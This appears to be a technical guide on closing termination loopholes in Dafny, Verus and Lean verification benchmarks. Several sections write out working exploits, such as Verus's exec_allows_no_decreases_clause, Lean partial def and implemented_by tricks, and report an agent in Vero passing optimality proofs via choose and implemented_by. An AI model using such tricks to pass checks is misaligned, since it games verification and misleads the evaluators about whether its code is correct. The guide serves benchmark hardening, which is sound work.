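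*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025) translates 488 mathematics problems into Dafny lemmas, which the model has to prove. The benchmark's validator, whose rules are published, first runs Dafny and rejects any solution whose own file produces an error or a warning. It then checks that the lemma's preconditions match the original exactly and that its postconditions include all the original ones, though the model may add more. Finally, it rejects `assume` statements and the `:axiom` attribute.

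This list doesn't name `decreases *` either, but the omission is harmless here because Dafny doesn't allow `decreases *` on a lemma. It would matter if the validator were reused for tasks in which the model writes a method. The validator compares `requires` and `ensures` clauses, so a solution that adds only `decreases *` to the signature would pass, and it would count as correct unless Dafny issued a warning.

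There is less evidence about how DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing programs to which the model adds the missing proof hints, handles `decreases *`. Bakšys and colleagues report that its weak evaluation scripts let solutions strengthen preconditions, weaken postconditions or introduce unsound axioms, but they don't mention termination. A script that misses a changed precondition could plausibly miss a new `decreases *` too, but that is a guess. Before relying on scores from DafnyBench, or from AxDafny, a 2026 project, a reader should check whether the evaluation code forbids `decreases *`.

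### Divergence without a marker

All of these guards assume that code which may diverge is marked `decreases *`. The `Omega` class in the previous section shows that this assumption failed in at least one version of Dafny, because the class's hidden recursion did not need that annotation.

*Proving False in Object-Oriented Verification Programs by Exploiting Non-Termination* applies the same idea to three verifiers, which differ in how well the non-termination had to be hidden. In Gobra, a function that called itself was enough. KeY, a verifier for Java, detected when a method depended on itself but accepted two methods that called each other. Dafny also checks recursion between methods, and it rejected a version of `Omega` that defined the stored function in the field's declaration. It accepted the class only when the constructor assigned the function.

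The paper tested Dafny 3.8.0. It is unclear whether current Dafny still accepts the class, since there appears to be no published retest. The vericoding and miniF2F-Dafny experiments both used the much newer version 4.11.0. Repeating the test requires updating the code, because Dafny 4 replaced the original listing's `function method` syntax. The updated listing belongs in the negative control, and builders should rerun it whenever they change Dafny versions.

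If Dafny still accepts it, neither banning `decreases *` nor supplying a signature without the star will help, and the wrapper will verify too. A blunt but practical defence is to reject solutions that declare classes or traits when the task uses none. The trick needs an object to store the function in, and most vericoding tasks ask for a single function, so this check would rarely reject honest solutions. It blocks the known construction but may not block every form of hidden recursion. Test runs offer some protection against the rest, because the program hangs if the recursion is in executable code and may return a wrong answer if it is in ghost code.

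## Requiring termination measures in Verus benchmarks

Verus now requires a termination measure for every loop and recursive function in executable code, much as Dafny does. Its protection is weaker because a model can switch the requirement off with a one-line attribute that, unlike Dafny's `decreases *`, doesn't also have to appear on the callers. A Verus benchmark therefore needs to use a recent release, ban the attribute, and compare each submission with its task.

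### When and why the default changed

The 2023 paper that introduced Verus, by Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, lists non-termination as acceptable in executable code. In late 2024, Verus still accepted a loop, printed by Aggarwal and colleagues, that had no termination measure. Verus now rejects such loops by default.

The best evidence for when Verus began requiring termination measures is *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, the VeruSyn paper. It refers to a Fall 2025 release that broke older programs by requiring these measures and by reorganising the namespaces from which programs import Verus' own definitions. The VeruSyn project may have skipped several releases when it updated Verus, so the requirement could be somewhat older.

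The same paper presents the change as a response to models that cheat with endless loops. This may be first-hand knowledge, since Jacob Lorch, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote a 2024 paper on Verus. The guide's chapter on the check gives no reason for it, but calls it a lint, meaning a tool that points out likely mistakes. This suggests that the developers also had human programmers in mind. The check is easy to evade, but a lint can be useful despite that.

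### The attribute that switches the check off

This function claims to return 42:

```
fn forty_two() -> (r: u64)
    ensures r == 42,
{
    loop { assert(true); }
    1
}
```

By default, Verus should reject it with the message "loop must have a decreases clause". Adding a measure won't help, but Verus should accept the function if this line stands above it:

```
#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
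```

The loop then needs no termination measure, and the postcondition follows from the contradiction after the loop, as in `rolling_max`. The documented rule implies both outcomes, but a builder should confirm them on the Verus release the benchmark uses.

According to Verus' *Attributes*, the attribute can apply to a function, module or crate, and affects everything inside it. A crate is Rust's unit of compilation, so in a single-file task it is the whole file.

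| Scope | Where the attribute can stand | Loops and recursion that no longer need a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Function | directly above the function | those in that function |
| Module | above the module or at its start | those in every function of the module |
| Crate | at the top of the main file, written with `#!` instead of `#` | all |

Rust also allows `#!` attributes at the start of a function's body. A template that supplies the signature and opening brace would keep `decreases *` out of a Dafny method but may not keep this attribute out of a Verus function.

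The attribute is much easier to search for than `decreases *` because its name is a single identifier, which a model can't split with spaces, line breaks or comments. A plain search for `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` finds it in all three scopes and both forms.

The search should cover the task files too. When old tasks stop verifying on a new release, the quickest repair is to put the attribute at the top of each file. Every submission then inherits the loophole, and a check that looks only at what the model added will miss it.

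### Calls to functions that never return

Even without the attribute on the task's own function, a submission can use an endless loop. Verus checks that a function terminates on the assumption that every function it calls also terminates. A model can therefore move the loop into a helper:

```
#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
fn helper()
    ensures false,
{
    loop { assert(true); }
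}

fn forty_two() -> (r: u64)
    ensures r == 42,
{
    helper();
    1
}
```

Here `forty_two` needs no measure because it contains neither a loop nor recursion. Its postcondition follows from the `false` in the helper's contract. Dafny would require `forty_two` to be marked `decreases *` because it calls the helper, and Creusot's optional termination check also covers callees.

This also means the wrapper recommended for Dafny doesn't detect divergence in Verus. A trusted function that calls the model's function would pass verification even if the model's function never returned. The wrapper can still catch a weakened contract, but the benchmark needs another way to find the attribute.

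Other features let a model avoid a termination proof, or any proof at all:

| Feature | What Verus accepts without proof | What to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` | loops and recursion without a measure | any use, in the task or the submission |
| `assume_termination` | that the marked function terminates | any use |
| `external_body` | that the body meets its contract | any use that isn't in the task |
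| `external` with `assume_specification` | a contract for code that Verus ignores | any use that isn't in the task |
| `assume`, `admit` | the stated fact, or the current goal | any use that isn't in the task |

Verus ignores an item marked `external` but reports an error if verified code refers to it, so the attribute alone is less dangerous than it looks. To call an `external` function from verified code, a model would also have to give it a trusted contract with the separate declaration `assume_specification`.

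According to the documentation, `assume_termination` is currently unneeded because the termination check doesn't examine callees. If a later release does examine them, the attribute could become the easiest way to get a non-terminating helper past the check. Since solutions don't need the attribute today, banning it now has no downside.

Verus also has a `--no-cheating` mode that flags `assume` statements. It may be a useful extra check, but a builder should test it on `forty_two` before relying on it to catch the termination attributes.

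Recursion without any of these features is harder to exploit. Verus' *decreases … when … via …* explains that functions are mutually recursive if each depends on the others, directly or through intermediate calls, and that the measure must decrease whenever one of them calls another. Splitting an endless recursion across two functions therefore doesn't hide it. The Dafny class `Omega` hid its recursion by calling a function stored in an object, so a benchmark builder could add a Rust version of this pattern to the negative control.

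### What the requirement demands of honest solutions

The measure is short for most loops. Besides the usual `n - i` for a counting loop, the prompt that the VeruSyn project used to update its data suggests `vec.len()` for a loop that removes elements from a vector, and the variable itself for a loop that repeatedly subtracts two from it. The prompt also includes a warning that putting the `decreases` clause before the invariants is a syntax error.

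Sometimes the right measure isn't enough. The Verus documentation defines a logarithm that calls itself on `n >> 1`, which is n halved and rounded down. The obvious measure is n, but Verus can't see by itself that `n >> 1` is smaller than n when n is above 1. The author has to add this line:

```
assert(n > 1 ==> (n >> 1) < n) by(bit_vector);
```

It passes the claim to a specialised procedure for reasoning about bits. The example is a specification function, but an executable loop that halves n the same way would probably need the same hint.

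Verus also handles mutual recursion slightly differently from Dafny, requiring all functions in a mutually recursive group to have measures with the same number of entries. In the Dafny manual's example, A(x) calls B(x), which calls A(x − 1), and giving B the measure `x, 0` is enough. In Verus, A needs a second entry as well, for example `x, 1`. The measure then falls on both calls, from (x, 1) to (x, 0) and from (x, 0) to (x − 1, 1).

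A model trained on Verus code from before termination measures were required may leave them out. In its evaluation, the VeruSyn project told o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to include measures, gave an example, and warned that verification would otherwise fail. Other benchmarks should do the same, or their scores will partly reflect whether a model's training data covered the new rule.

### Comparing the submission with the task

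When a model must leave the executable code unchanged, a benchmark can't check for changes by comparing the raw text, because a legitimate proof adds invariants and assertions inside the function body. Three projects have built checkers for this kind of task.

VeruSyn's checker parses both the original program and the model's output into syntax trees, which represent the nested structure of the code. It then works as follows:

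1. For each leaf of a tree, such as a name or a number, it computes an MD5 hash of the text. MD5 turns any text into a 128-bit number.
2. For each larger node, it combines a hash of the node's type with the hashes of its parts.
3. For each function in the original, it finds the function of the same name in the output. It rejects the output if that function is missing or if the hashes of the two specifications differ.

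As printed, the algorithm hashes each function's specification but not its body. The model's change to `rolling_max` leaves both postconditions the same, so the hashes match and the algorithm reports that the programs are compatible. The algorithm also examines only functions that exist in the original program, which allows new lemmas but also new executable helpers.

The printed algorithm combines hashes with `|`, which presumably means joining them end to end. Anyone who copies it directly into code may get a bitwise OR instead, since that is what `|` means in many programming languages. A bitwise OR sets a bit to 1 if either input has a 1 there. A bit of an MD5 hash is 0 about half the time, so after an OR over k different hashes it is still 0 with probability 2^−k. For a specification with 20 different nodes, the chance that all 128 bits are 1 is (1 − 2^−20)^128, or about 99.99%. Almost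 any two specifications of that size would then have the same hash, and the check would accept nearly every change.

VeruSyn's checker also looks for added uses of `assume`, `admit`, `assert(false)`, `external_body` and `axiom`, but not for the attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause`. If the implementation matches the paper, a model could add an endless loop and this attribute, and the output would pass the specification check, the keyword check and Verus itself. The paper reports no such case. Its dataset is public, so searching for the attribute would show whether any of the 6.9 million programs use it.

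The list's ban on `assert(false)` is likely to reject honest proofs. Verus has to prove this assertion and doesn't assume it, and a proof by contradiction normally uses it to show that a case can't occur. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) includes a legitimate proof by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that contains this statement. The paper also reports that the model uses proof by contradiction more often than human experts do, so the ban could reject some of its correct solutions.

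The check in *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros et al., 2026) would catch the loop in `rolling_max`. *TLA-Verus* translates models of distributed systems into Verus and has language models prove properties of them. It uses lynette, a tool from the earlier AutoVerus project, to remove proof annotations from the original and submitted files and then compare the executable bodies. In `rolling_max`, lynette would remove the assertion inside the added `loop` but keep the `loop` itself, which the original doesn't have. Lynette also compares signatures, contracts and the bodies of specification functions. A submission may add proof and specification items but not executable ones, so it can't add a non-terminating helper either.

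By design, Lynette doesn't inspect proofs, so Strelbytska and colleagues added a check for escape hatches that appear in the submission but not in the task. Their examples include importing `admit` under the name `shh` and hiding `assume(false)` inside a macro, both of which leave the original keyword in the file.

The examples don't include the termination attribute. This doesn't matter for the project's own tasks, because the model writes only the body of a proof function, which must terminate anyway. The project also ran models on VerusBench, a set of 150 small Rust functions, where the model returns the whole file. A model could perhaps use the attribute there to skip the termination proof for a loop that the task already contains. It would still be proving something about the original program, and lynette would reject any loop it added.

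VeruSAGE-Bench consists of 849 proof tasks from larger Rust systems. Yang and colleagues gave coding agents a checker called `verus-checker`, which reports illegal changes to the task file. Their prompt forbids changing executable code or contracts, using `assume` or `admit`, and adding axioms or `external_body`, but it doesn't mention `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause`. An agent that followed the prompt couldn't add a loop to executable code, so the omission probably had little effect. The tasks also contain few loops, an average of about 0.08 per task, compared with 1.6 in VerusBench.

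VeruSAGE-Bench also shows why a benchmark sometimes can't ban escape hatches outright. Its task files contain annotations that make Verus trust every function except the one the model has to prove, so a checker that rejected all such annotations would reject every submission. The checker has to look for added annotations instead, and it should compare them function by function, because a model could keep the total the same by moving an annotation from an easy function to the one it has to prove.

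| | VeruSyn | TLA-Verus | VeruSAGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | hash for each function | structural comparison | prompt forbids changes, checker reports them |
| Executable bodies | not covered as printed | compared without proof annotations | prompt forbids changes, checker reports illegal ones |
| New escape hatches | five keywords | several, including `assume` and `external_body` | prompt forbids several |
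| Termination attribute | not listed | not among the examples | not in the prompt |

### Steps for a new benchmark

Tasks in which the model writes the program need a different comparison, because there is no original body to compare with. The benchmark can still check the contract and any specification functions, but it has to rely on Verus and the bans to keep out endless loops. A reasonable procedure is:

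1. **Pin a Verus release that requires measures.** Strelbytska and colleagues used release 0.2026.04.19.6f7d4de, whose number includes the date. They pinned it because Verus' syntax changes between releases, and a later version would have failed all their tasks at compile time. Pinning also has a drawback: a benchmark pinned to an older release for reproducibility keeps the old loophole.
2. **Remove the attribute from the task files.** Add measures to the tasks' own loops where necessary, and drop any task whose loops aren't meant to stop.
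3. **Refuse both termination attributes in submissions.** Search the whole file for their names, whatever the scope, and compare other escape hatches with those in the task.
4. **Compare the submission with the task by syntax tree.** For proof-only tasks, include the executable bodies and refuse new executable functions. For tasks that ask for code, compare everything except the part that the model was asked to write.
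5. **Run these checks where the model can't change the result.** In the TLA-Verus pipeline, the scripts that decide whether to accept a proof run under a separate user account from the model that writes it.
6. **Test the whole setup on known cases.** `forty_two` should fail verification without the attribute. With the attribute, it should pass Verus but fail the benchmark's own filter, as should the version with the helper. An ordinary loop with a correct measure should pass both.

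The harness can do part of the fourth step by limiting what the model can edit. In the model evaluation by Strelbytska and colleagues, the model returned only the body of one proof function and the harness inserted it into the original file, so the model couldn't change the rest of the file.

### Updating older data

Moving existing programs to a release that requires measures can be expensive. The VeruSyn project gave the programs that failed on the new release to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model for code, and asked it to rename the old imports and add measures. It then ran Verus and the cheat checker again, and removed the programs that still failed. The losses varied between parts of the dataset:

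| Part of the dataset | Verified before | Verified after |
|---|---|---|
| First round, written freely | 1.0 million | 0.9 million |
| First round, based on the Verus tutorial | 0.3 million | 0.2 million |
| Second round, written freely | 5.3 million | 4.9 million |
| Second round, based on the Verus tutorial | 1.1 million | 0.9 million |
| Total | 7.7 million | 6.9 million |

The drop of 0.8 million is only a rough upper bound on the number of divergent programs, since it includes terminating programs that the model failed to update. In the second round, about 18% of the tutorial-based programs disappeared, compared with 8% of the others. The tutorial-based programs use a wider range of Verus features, so they may have been harder to update for reasons unrelated to endless loops.

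A builder can use the attribute to separate missing termination proofs from other problems. After updating the imports, the builder can run each program twice on the new release, once without the attribute and once with it at the top of the file. A program that fails both times has some other problem. A program that passes only with the attribute fails without it because it lacks a termination proof. This second group would still contain many loops that terminate, but it would be a much better place to look for non-terminating ones than the full set of 0.8 million programs.

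### Which published scores predate the change

An old Verus score is most doubtful if the model wrote the executable code and the verifier did not require measures.

| Source of the scores | Does the model write executable code? | Verus release |
|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) | yes | before the change |
| Bursuc and colleagues (2025) | yes | probably before |
| *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) | yes | unclear |
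| Yang and colleagues (2025) | no | unclear |
| VeruSyn (2026) | no | apparently after |
| Strelbytska and colleagues (2026) | no | April 2026 |

The vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues appeared in September 2025, so its experiments probably used a Verus release from before the change, though this needs checking in the code. The VeruSyn evaluation appears to have used a newer release, because its prompt includes a warning that missing termination measures cause failure.

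The change also makes it harder to compare scores on the same benchmark. According to Yang and colleagues, older models such as GPT-4o reached over 70% on earlier benchmarks like VerusBench with specialised agents. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.3% of VerusBench in the evaluation by Strelbytska and colleagues, which used a release that requires termination measures. VerusBench has about 240 loops, or 1.6 per task. The newer model therefore had more to prove, so the gap between the two scores probably understates the improvement.

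The same problem could affect comparisons within one paper. VeruSyn also fine-tuned models on two older datasets, from AlphaVerus and SAFE, and reported much lower scores for those models on larger Rust systems. If the older datasets still contained loops without termination measures, the models would have learned to write proofs that the newer Verus rejects. This can't explain much of the gap on VeruSAGE-Bench, where loops are rare, but it could have lowered the two models' scores on VerusBench.

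## Requiring total functions in Lean benchmarks

A model gains less from writing an endless loop in Lean than in Verus. A Lean proof is about a mathematical function, which has a value for every input, so a call that never returns doesn't let the model prove a contradiction. The main risk in Lean is that the function in the proof may differ from the program that runs.

### Why an ordinary definition terminates

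Lean's logic has no recursive functions. Breitner (2025), in *Recursive Definitions in Lean*, describes how Lean translates the recursive definitions that programmers write into a form the logic understands. Two of the translations require termination:

- **Structural recursion**: every recursive call receives a smaller part of the argument, such as the tail of a list. Lean checks this itself.
- **Well-founded recursion**: a termination measure decreases on every recursive call, and Lean needs a proof that it does.

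This function, which counts how often a number can be halved before it reaches 1, needs the second kind:

```
def halvings (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n ≤ 1 then 0 else 1 + halvings (n / 2)
termination_by n
```

The measure is n, and Lean has to prove that n / 2 is smaller than n when n is above 1. Lean can often find such proofs itself; otherwise, the author adds one in a `decreasing_by` clause. A function defined as `spin n := spin n` fails both ways because its argument never gets smaller.

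The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* and F*'s manual give the same reason for this rule. Without it, an endless loop could have the type `Empty`, which has no values, and so could be used to prove any theorem.

### What partial def allows

The keyword `partial` lets an author skip the termination proof:

```
partial def spin (n : Nat) : Nat := spin n
```

Lean compiles this as written, so `spin 3` never returns. In the logic, however, `spin` is an opaque constant. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean's proof-checking kernel never unfolds it, and soundness requires only that the return type have at least one value.

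In proofs, `spin` is therefore an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. Lean can prove that `spin 3` is at least 0, because that is true of every natural number, but not that it equals 42. Even `bogus`, which returns its own result plus one, is harmless as a `partial def`, because Lean never adds its defining equation to the logic.

A `partial def` is a much weaker loophole than an endless loop in Verus, which lets a function verify against any postcondition, even an impossible one. A model that writes a sorting function as a `partial def` returning a plain list can't prove the result is sorted, because Lean's proofs treat the result as an unknown list, which might not be sorted.

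But the return type can carry the specification. In Lean, `{r : Nat // r = 42}` is the type of natural numbers that come with a proof that they equal 42:

```
instance : Nonempty {r : Nat // r = 42} := ⟨⟨42, rfl⟩⟩

partial def search (n : Nat) : {r : Nat // r = 42} := search n

def fortyTwo (n : Nat) : Nat := (search n).val

theorem fortyTwo_ok (n : Nat) : fortyTwo n = 42 :=
  (search n).property
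```

Every value of the return type satisfies the specification, so the unknown value of `search n` does too. The theorem holds even though `fortyTwo` never returns. The model must still prove that a correct answer exists, which it does in the first line, so it can't satisfy an impossible specification this way. But it can avoid computing the answer. For a shortest-path task, proving that a shortest path exists is much easier than verifying an algorithm that finds one.

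This construction follows from the documented rule, but WybeCoder's paper and the two other Lean projects discussed below don't report a model using it. A benchmark's negative control should include it, along with a check that the Lean release in use accepts it.

The example also shows that a definition can call a `partial` function without being marked `partial` itself, as `fortyTwo` does. Lean's `while` loop has long relied on a partial library function, so a model could write a definition containing `while true do pure ()` that compiles without `partial` appearing anywhere in the file. Newer releases may handle this differently.

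### Running different code from the code in the proof

Three other features can separate what Lean proves from what the computer runs.

An `unsafe` definition can use unrestricted recursion and operations that break the logic's assumptions, such as treating a value of one type as a value of another. A model can't cheat with an `unsafe` definition alone, because only other `unsafe` declarations can refer to it, and a benchmark's theorem is not `unsafe`.

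The attribute `implemented_by` makes the compiler run a different function in place of the one in the proof. `extern` does the same with a function from outside Lean, usually written in C. Lean doesn't check that the two functions agree:

```
@[implemented_by spin]
def answer (n : Nat) : Nat := 42

theorem answer_ok (n : Nat) : answer n = 42 := rfl
```

The theorem is about the constant 42, while the compiled program calls `spin` and never returns.

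*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 43 Lean repositories in which agents write both code and proofs, describes a case from its development. An agent had to implement a function for the cost of a shortest path. It defined the function as "the minimum cost, if one exists", using Lean's `choose` operator, which picks a value known to exist without giving a way to find it. The optimality proofs were then trivial, because the function was defined as the answer the specification required. The agent used `implemented_by` to make the compiled program run a real shortest-path algorithm, about which it had proved nothing.

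That program terminated and gave the same results as the reference on 20,440 generated graphs, so tests would not have revealed the missing proof. If `spin` had replaced the real algorithm, the proofs would have succeeded in the same way, and only a test run would have exposed the endless recursion. Ye and colleagues point out that strengthening a specification doesn't help when it allows only one correct answer, because `choose` will always pick that answer.

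### How partial_fixpoint brings partial correctness back

Lean 4.17.0 introduced a third way to translate recursion, `partial_fixpoint`, in March 2025. Breitner (2025), in *F91 in Lean*, says that it can model functions that may not terminate and still let authors prove facts about them. These functions usually return an `Option`, which is either `some r`, with a result r, or `none`. A discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), the Lean community's chat forum, uses this example:

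```
def myFn (a b : Int) : Option Int :=
  if a = 0 then some b else myFn (a - 2) (b + 1)
partial_fixpoint
```

With a = 4 and b = 0, the function returns `some 2`. With a = 3, a drops to 1, then −1, and never reaches 0. The definition is still consistent, because a mathematical function that returns `none` wherever the program would run forever satisfies the equation. The Lean Language Reference's *Partial Fixpoint Recursion* explains that Lean uses such a function only to prove the equation, and that the compiled code runs the definition as written.

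Lean also generates a theorem called `partial_correctness`, which covers only calls that return `some r`. It can show, for example, that any result r satisfies a = 2(r − b):

1. If a is 0, the result is b, and 0 = 2(b − b).
2. Otherwise, assume the claim for the recursive call, so a − 2 = 2(r − (b + 1)). Adding 2 to both sides gives a = 2(r − b).

For a = 3 and b = 0, no integer r satisfies the claim. Lean can therefore prove that `myFn 3 0` equals `none`, even though the compiled call never returns.

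A function defined as `f x := f x` with `partial_fixpoint` satisfies any specification of the form "for every r, if f x = some r, then Q holds", whatever Q is. In the proof, the model may assume the claim for the recursive call, which is the function's entire body. Partial correctness in Hoare logic has the same loophole. An ordinary function that always returns `none` would also satisfy the specification.

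### CLEVER's "there exists a result"

The CLEVER benchmark appears to guard against such cases. Its specifications say that a result exists, as in this example quoted by Gloeckle and colleagues:

```
def problem_spec
    (implementation : List Int → Int → Bool)
    (q : List Int) (w : Int) :=
  let spec (result : Bool) :=
    result ↔ (List.Palindrome q) ∧ (List.sum q ≤ w)
  ∃ result, implementation q w = result ∧ spec result
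```

The function should return true exactly when the list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. The last line is the proposition that some result both equals the implementation's output and satisfies the specification.

Gloeckle and colleagues argue that the existence claim adds nothing, because Lean functions are always total. For any function f and input x, this proves that a result exists:

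```
⟨f x, rfl⟩
```

The proof uses `f x` itself as the result, and `rfl` proves that `f x` equals `f x`. The whole last line of the specification is therefore equivalent to `spec (implementation q w)`. The last line implies `spec (implementation q w)` because `result` equals `implementation q w`, and the converse holds because `implementation q w` can serve as `result`.

Their conclusion is right, but their reason applies only to Lean's logic. A `partial def` can have the same type as any other function, and the one-line proof works for it too. For example, `⟨spin 3, rfl⟩` proves that `spin 3` has a result, although running it never produces one. Proving that a result exists therefore can't serve as a termination check.

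It does become useful with a small change. If the implementation returns an `Option`, the specification can require this:

```
∃ r, implementation x = some r ∧ spec r
```

The proof `⟨f x, rfl⟩` no longer works, because `f x` might be `none`. A function defined with `partial_fixpoint` can satisfy this version only if the model proves that the function returns a result.

### Functions with a step budget

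The same change is needed for functions that limit their own number of steps. Lean programmers often call the limit fuel. Each recursive call uses up one unit, so the recursion is structural and Lean accepts it without a termination measure. Here is division by repeated subtraction:

```
def divLoop : Nat → Nat → Nat → Option Nat
  | 0,        _, _ => none
  | fuel + 1, a, b =>
      if a < b then some 0
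      else (divLoop fuel (a - b) b).map (· + 1)

def divide (a b : Nat) : Option Nat := divLoop (a + 1) a b
```

With a = 7 and b = 2, the function subtracts 2 three times and returns `some 3`. With b = 0, subtracting b never changes a, so a loop without fuel would run forever. This version returns `none` when the fuel runs out.

A function that runs out of fuel returns a wrong or missing answer instead of running forever, so the specification has to rule that answer out. For example, a specification for `divide a b` might require only that q·b ≤ a < (q + 1)·b whenever the result is `some q`. A model could then pass by writing a function that starts the loop with no fuel and always returns `none`. The specification should instead require that, for b > 0, there is a q such that `divide a b = some q` and the inequalities hold.

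To meet that requirement, the model has to prove that the fuel is sufficient. In this case, the claim is that `divLoop` returns a result whenever b > 0 and the fuel is greater than a:

1. The fuel can't be 0, because no natural number a is smaller than 0.
2. If a < b, the function returns `some 0`.
3. Otherwise, the next call has one unit less fuel, but a has fallen by at least 1, so the fuel is still greater than a.

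This is a termination proof with `a` as the measure. A large constant amount of fuel, such as a billion units, might pass every test, but this proof would fail because some inputs need more.

Without `Option`, the default value can look like a real answer. If `divLoop` returned 0 when its fuel ran out, a specification that required only q·b ≤ a would accept 0 as the quotient of 7 and 2. A specification with both inequalities would reject it.

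Even an ordinary total function may take far longer than anyone can wait, so a benchmark needs runtime checks as well.

### Loops in Velvet

WybeCoder requires imperative code written in Velvet, a Dafny-like language embedded in Lean. Termination is a separate proof obligation for Velvet loops. The model writes the measure in a `decreasing` clause, and Velvet generates a proof goal for it alongside the goals for the invariants.

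Natural-number subtraction in Lean stops at zero, which can make an obvious termination measure fail. One example in WybeCoder's prompt finds an integer square root by increasing i while i·i ≤ x. For x = 1, the measure x − i starts at 1, falls to 0, and stays at 0 when i reaches 2, so the proof fails. The example instead uses x + 1 − i, which takes the values 2, 1 and 0.

Loops that stop when a flag changes can need a slightly more complex measure. In the Heapsort that Claude Opus 4.5 verified, each iteration either moves further down the heap or sets `done` to true. The loop's measure is `heapSize - idx + (if done then 0 else 1)`. Moving down increases `idx`, which lowers the first term, and setting `done` to true lowers the second.

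WybeCoder's prompt tells the model that every loop needs a `decreasing` measure under total correctness, and the example files select that mode with this line:

```
set_option loom.semantics.termination "total"
```

The requirement therefore depends on a setting that the model writes itself, because the prompt asks for a complete file, including the options. Gloeckle and colleagues describe a language-model judge that checks whether the code is really imperative, but they don't describe a check that the setting is unchanged. If a model switched to partial correctness, an endless loop would probably pass verification, though they report no such case. A harness can prevent this by adding the header itself and rejecting any later use of the option.

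### What Maestro and Vero enforce

*MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which one agent writes Lean code, others prove it correct, and a coordinator decides what to do when a proof fails. The coding agent's instructions require code that is "total, computable, and kernel-checkable". They forbid `partial def`, `unsafe`, `implemented_by`, `opaque`, `axiom` and any `sorry` in the implementation, including in a termination proof. By comparison, the vericoding prompts name `unsafe` and `extern` but not `partial def` or `implemented_by`.

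These rules also help honest agents. The instructions call for loops and recursion with "usable equations", which a `partial def` doesn't provide, so the agents that write the proofs couldn't work with it.

A second agent receives the same list and judges the code. It also runs the function on a few inputs, which should reveal an implementation that hangs. But both agents are language models following a prompt, and the paper describes no automatic check for the forbidden features. A benchmark that assumes the coding agent may cheat needs such a check.

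Vero's grader is stricter, and most of it doesn't depend on a model's judgement:

1. **It rebuilds the repository.** The grader takes only the text between marked points in the agent's files and inserts it into a clean copy. The agent can't weaken a specification or delete a theorem, because everything outside the markers returns to the original.
2. **It checks axioms.** For each scored theorem, the command `#print axioms` lists the unproved assumptions behind the proof. Vero accepts only Lean's three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, unless a curator has approved others for that repository.
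3. **It screens new declarations.** A rule-based filter flags suspicious ones, such as a comparison of floating-point numbers that is always true, and a language model judges most of the flagged cases. A separate rule voids the whole run if an implementation file contains `implemented_by`.

The third layer is meant to catch declarations that separate the logic from the running program, which would include the `search` example above. The published examples cover altered comparisons, false decision procedures and `implemented_by`, but not `partial def`, so anyone who reuses the design should add it explicitly.

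### What an axiom check can show

The axiom check rejected 368 results in Vero's evaluation, mostly because of `native_decide`, a tactic that proves a claim by running compiled code and trusting the answer. In one run, GPT-5.5 used it to check that an encoding worked for all 58 digits of an alphabet. The claim was true, but 28 of that run's 53 specifications failed because their proofs depended on the tactic.

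Rejecting `native_decide` matters because the tactic lets a program's runtime behavior affect what can be proved. Suppose a function returns `true` in the logic, but `implemented_by` makes the compiled version return `false`. An ordinary proof shows that the result is `true`, `native_decide` shows that it is `false`, and anything can be proved from the contradiction. The axiom check catches this because a proof that uses `native_decide` depends on an extra axiom.

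Vero also catches fake termination proofs. If someone defines `bogus n := bogus n + 1` and writes `decreasing_by sorry`, Lean accepts the equation with a warning, and 0 = 1 follows. Any theorem that uses the equation depends on the axiom `sorryAx`, so Vero doesn't count the theorem as proved.

A `partial def` leaves no such trace, because an opaque constant isn't an axiom. For `fortyTwo_ok`, the command should list at most standard axioms.

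| Feature | What the proof is about | What runs | Does the axiom check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary `def` | the function as written | the same function | nothing to catch |
| `def` with `sorry` as its termination proof | the function as written | the same function, which may never return | yes |
| `partial def` | an unknown value of the return type | the function as written, which may never return | no |
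| `partial_fixpoint` | a function that satisfies the equation | the function as written, which may never return | no |
| `implemented_by`, `extern` | the visible definition | other code | no |

A clean axiom list therefore shows that the theorem has a proof without unapproved assumptions. It doesn't show that the compiled function returns.

To find partial definitions, a harness can search for `partial` as a whole word after removing comments and strings. Matching the whole word avoids rejecting names such as `partialSum`, but the search misses partial functions in libraries, including the one that implements `while`. A more thorough check would use Lean's record of definitions to check everything the implementation depends on. It would reject `implemented_by`, `extern` and opaque constants unless the benchmark has approved them, as it must for some library functions.

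### Reading scores on VERINA and AlgoVeri

Systems tested on the same benchmark may follow different termination rules. On VERINA, WybeCoder scored 74% in Velvet, where loops need measures, while Maestro solved all 189 tasks with ordinary Lean functions and the bans in its prompts. AlgoVeri, a set of 77 classical algorithms, is available in more than one language. Li and colleagues report 75 or 76 solved tasks in Lean with their four main models, compared with 65 for IDS, which works in Dafny. Interpreting the Dafny result requires knowing whether the harness allowed `decreases *`.

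A ban in one system's prompt doesn't apply to other submissions to the same benchmark. Before comparing scores on VERINA or AlgoVeri, a reader should check whether the evaluation code rejects `partial def`, `implemented_by` and `extern`, or whether each system set its own rules.

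## Reviewing specifications before a benchmark is released

The guards in the last three sections act on what a model submits. They can't repair a faulty task, so a reviewer has to check each task for three faults that concern termination:

- **The task file already permits divergence.** Examples are `decreases *` on a Dafny signature, the attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` in a Verus file, and a Lean specification that constrains a result only if the function returns one. A text search finds the first two, but someone has to read the Lean specification.
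- **No input meets the precondition.** Every program then verifies, even when the verifier requires termination measures.
- **For some permitted input, no output meets the postcondition.** No terminating program can then verify.

### Preconditions that no input meets

The condition 0 < p < 1 makes sense for a probability, but no value satisfies it if the task declares p as an integer. Any proof about the function can then start from a contradiction, so `return 0` and an endless loop both pass.

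A reviewer can test for a contradictory precondition by giving the verifier a body that begins with `assert false`. If the verifier accepts the body, the precondition is contradictory. A rejection doesn't prove that the precondition can be met, because the solver may have failed to find the contradiction. A safer test is to store one concrete input with each task and have the verifier confirm that the input meets the precondition.

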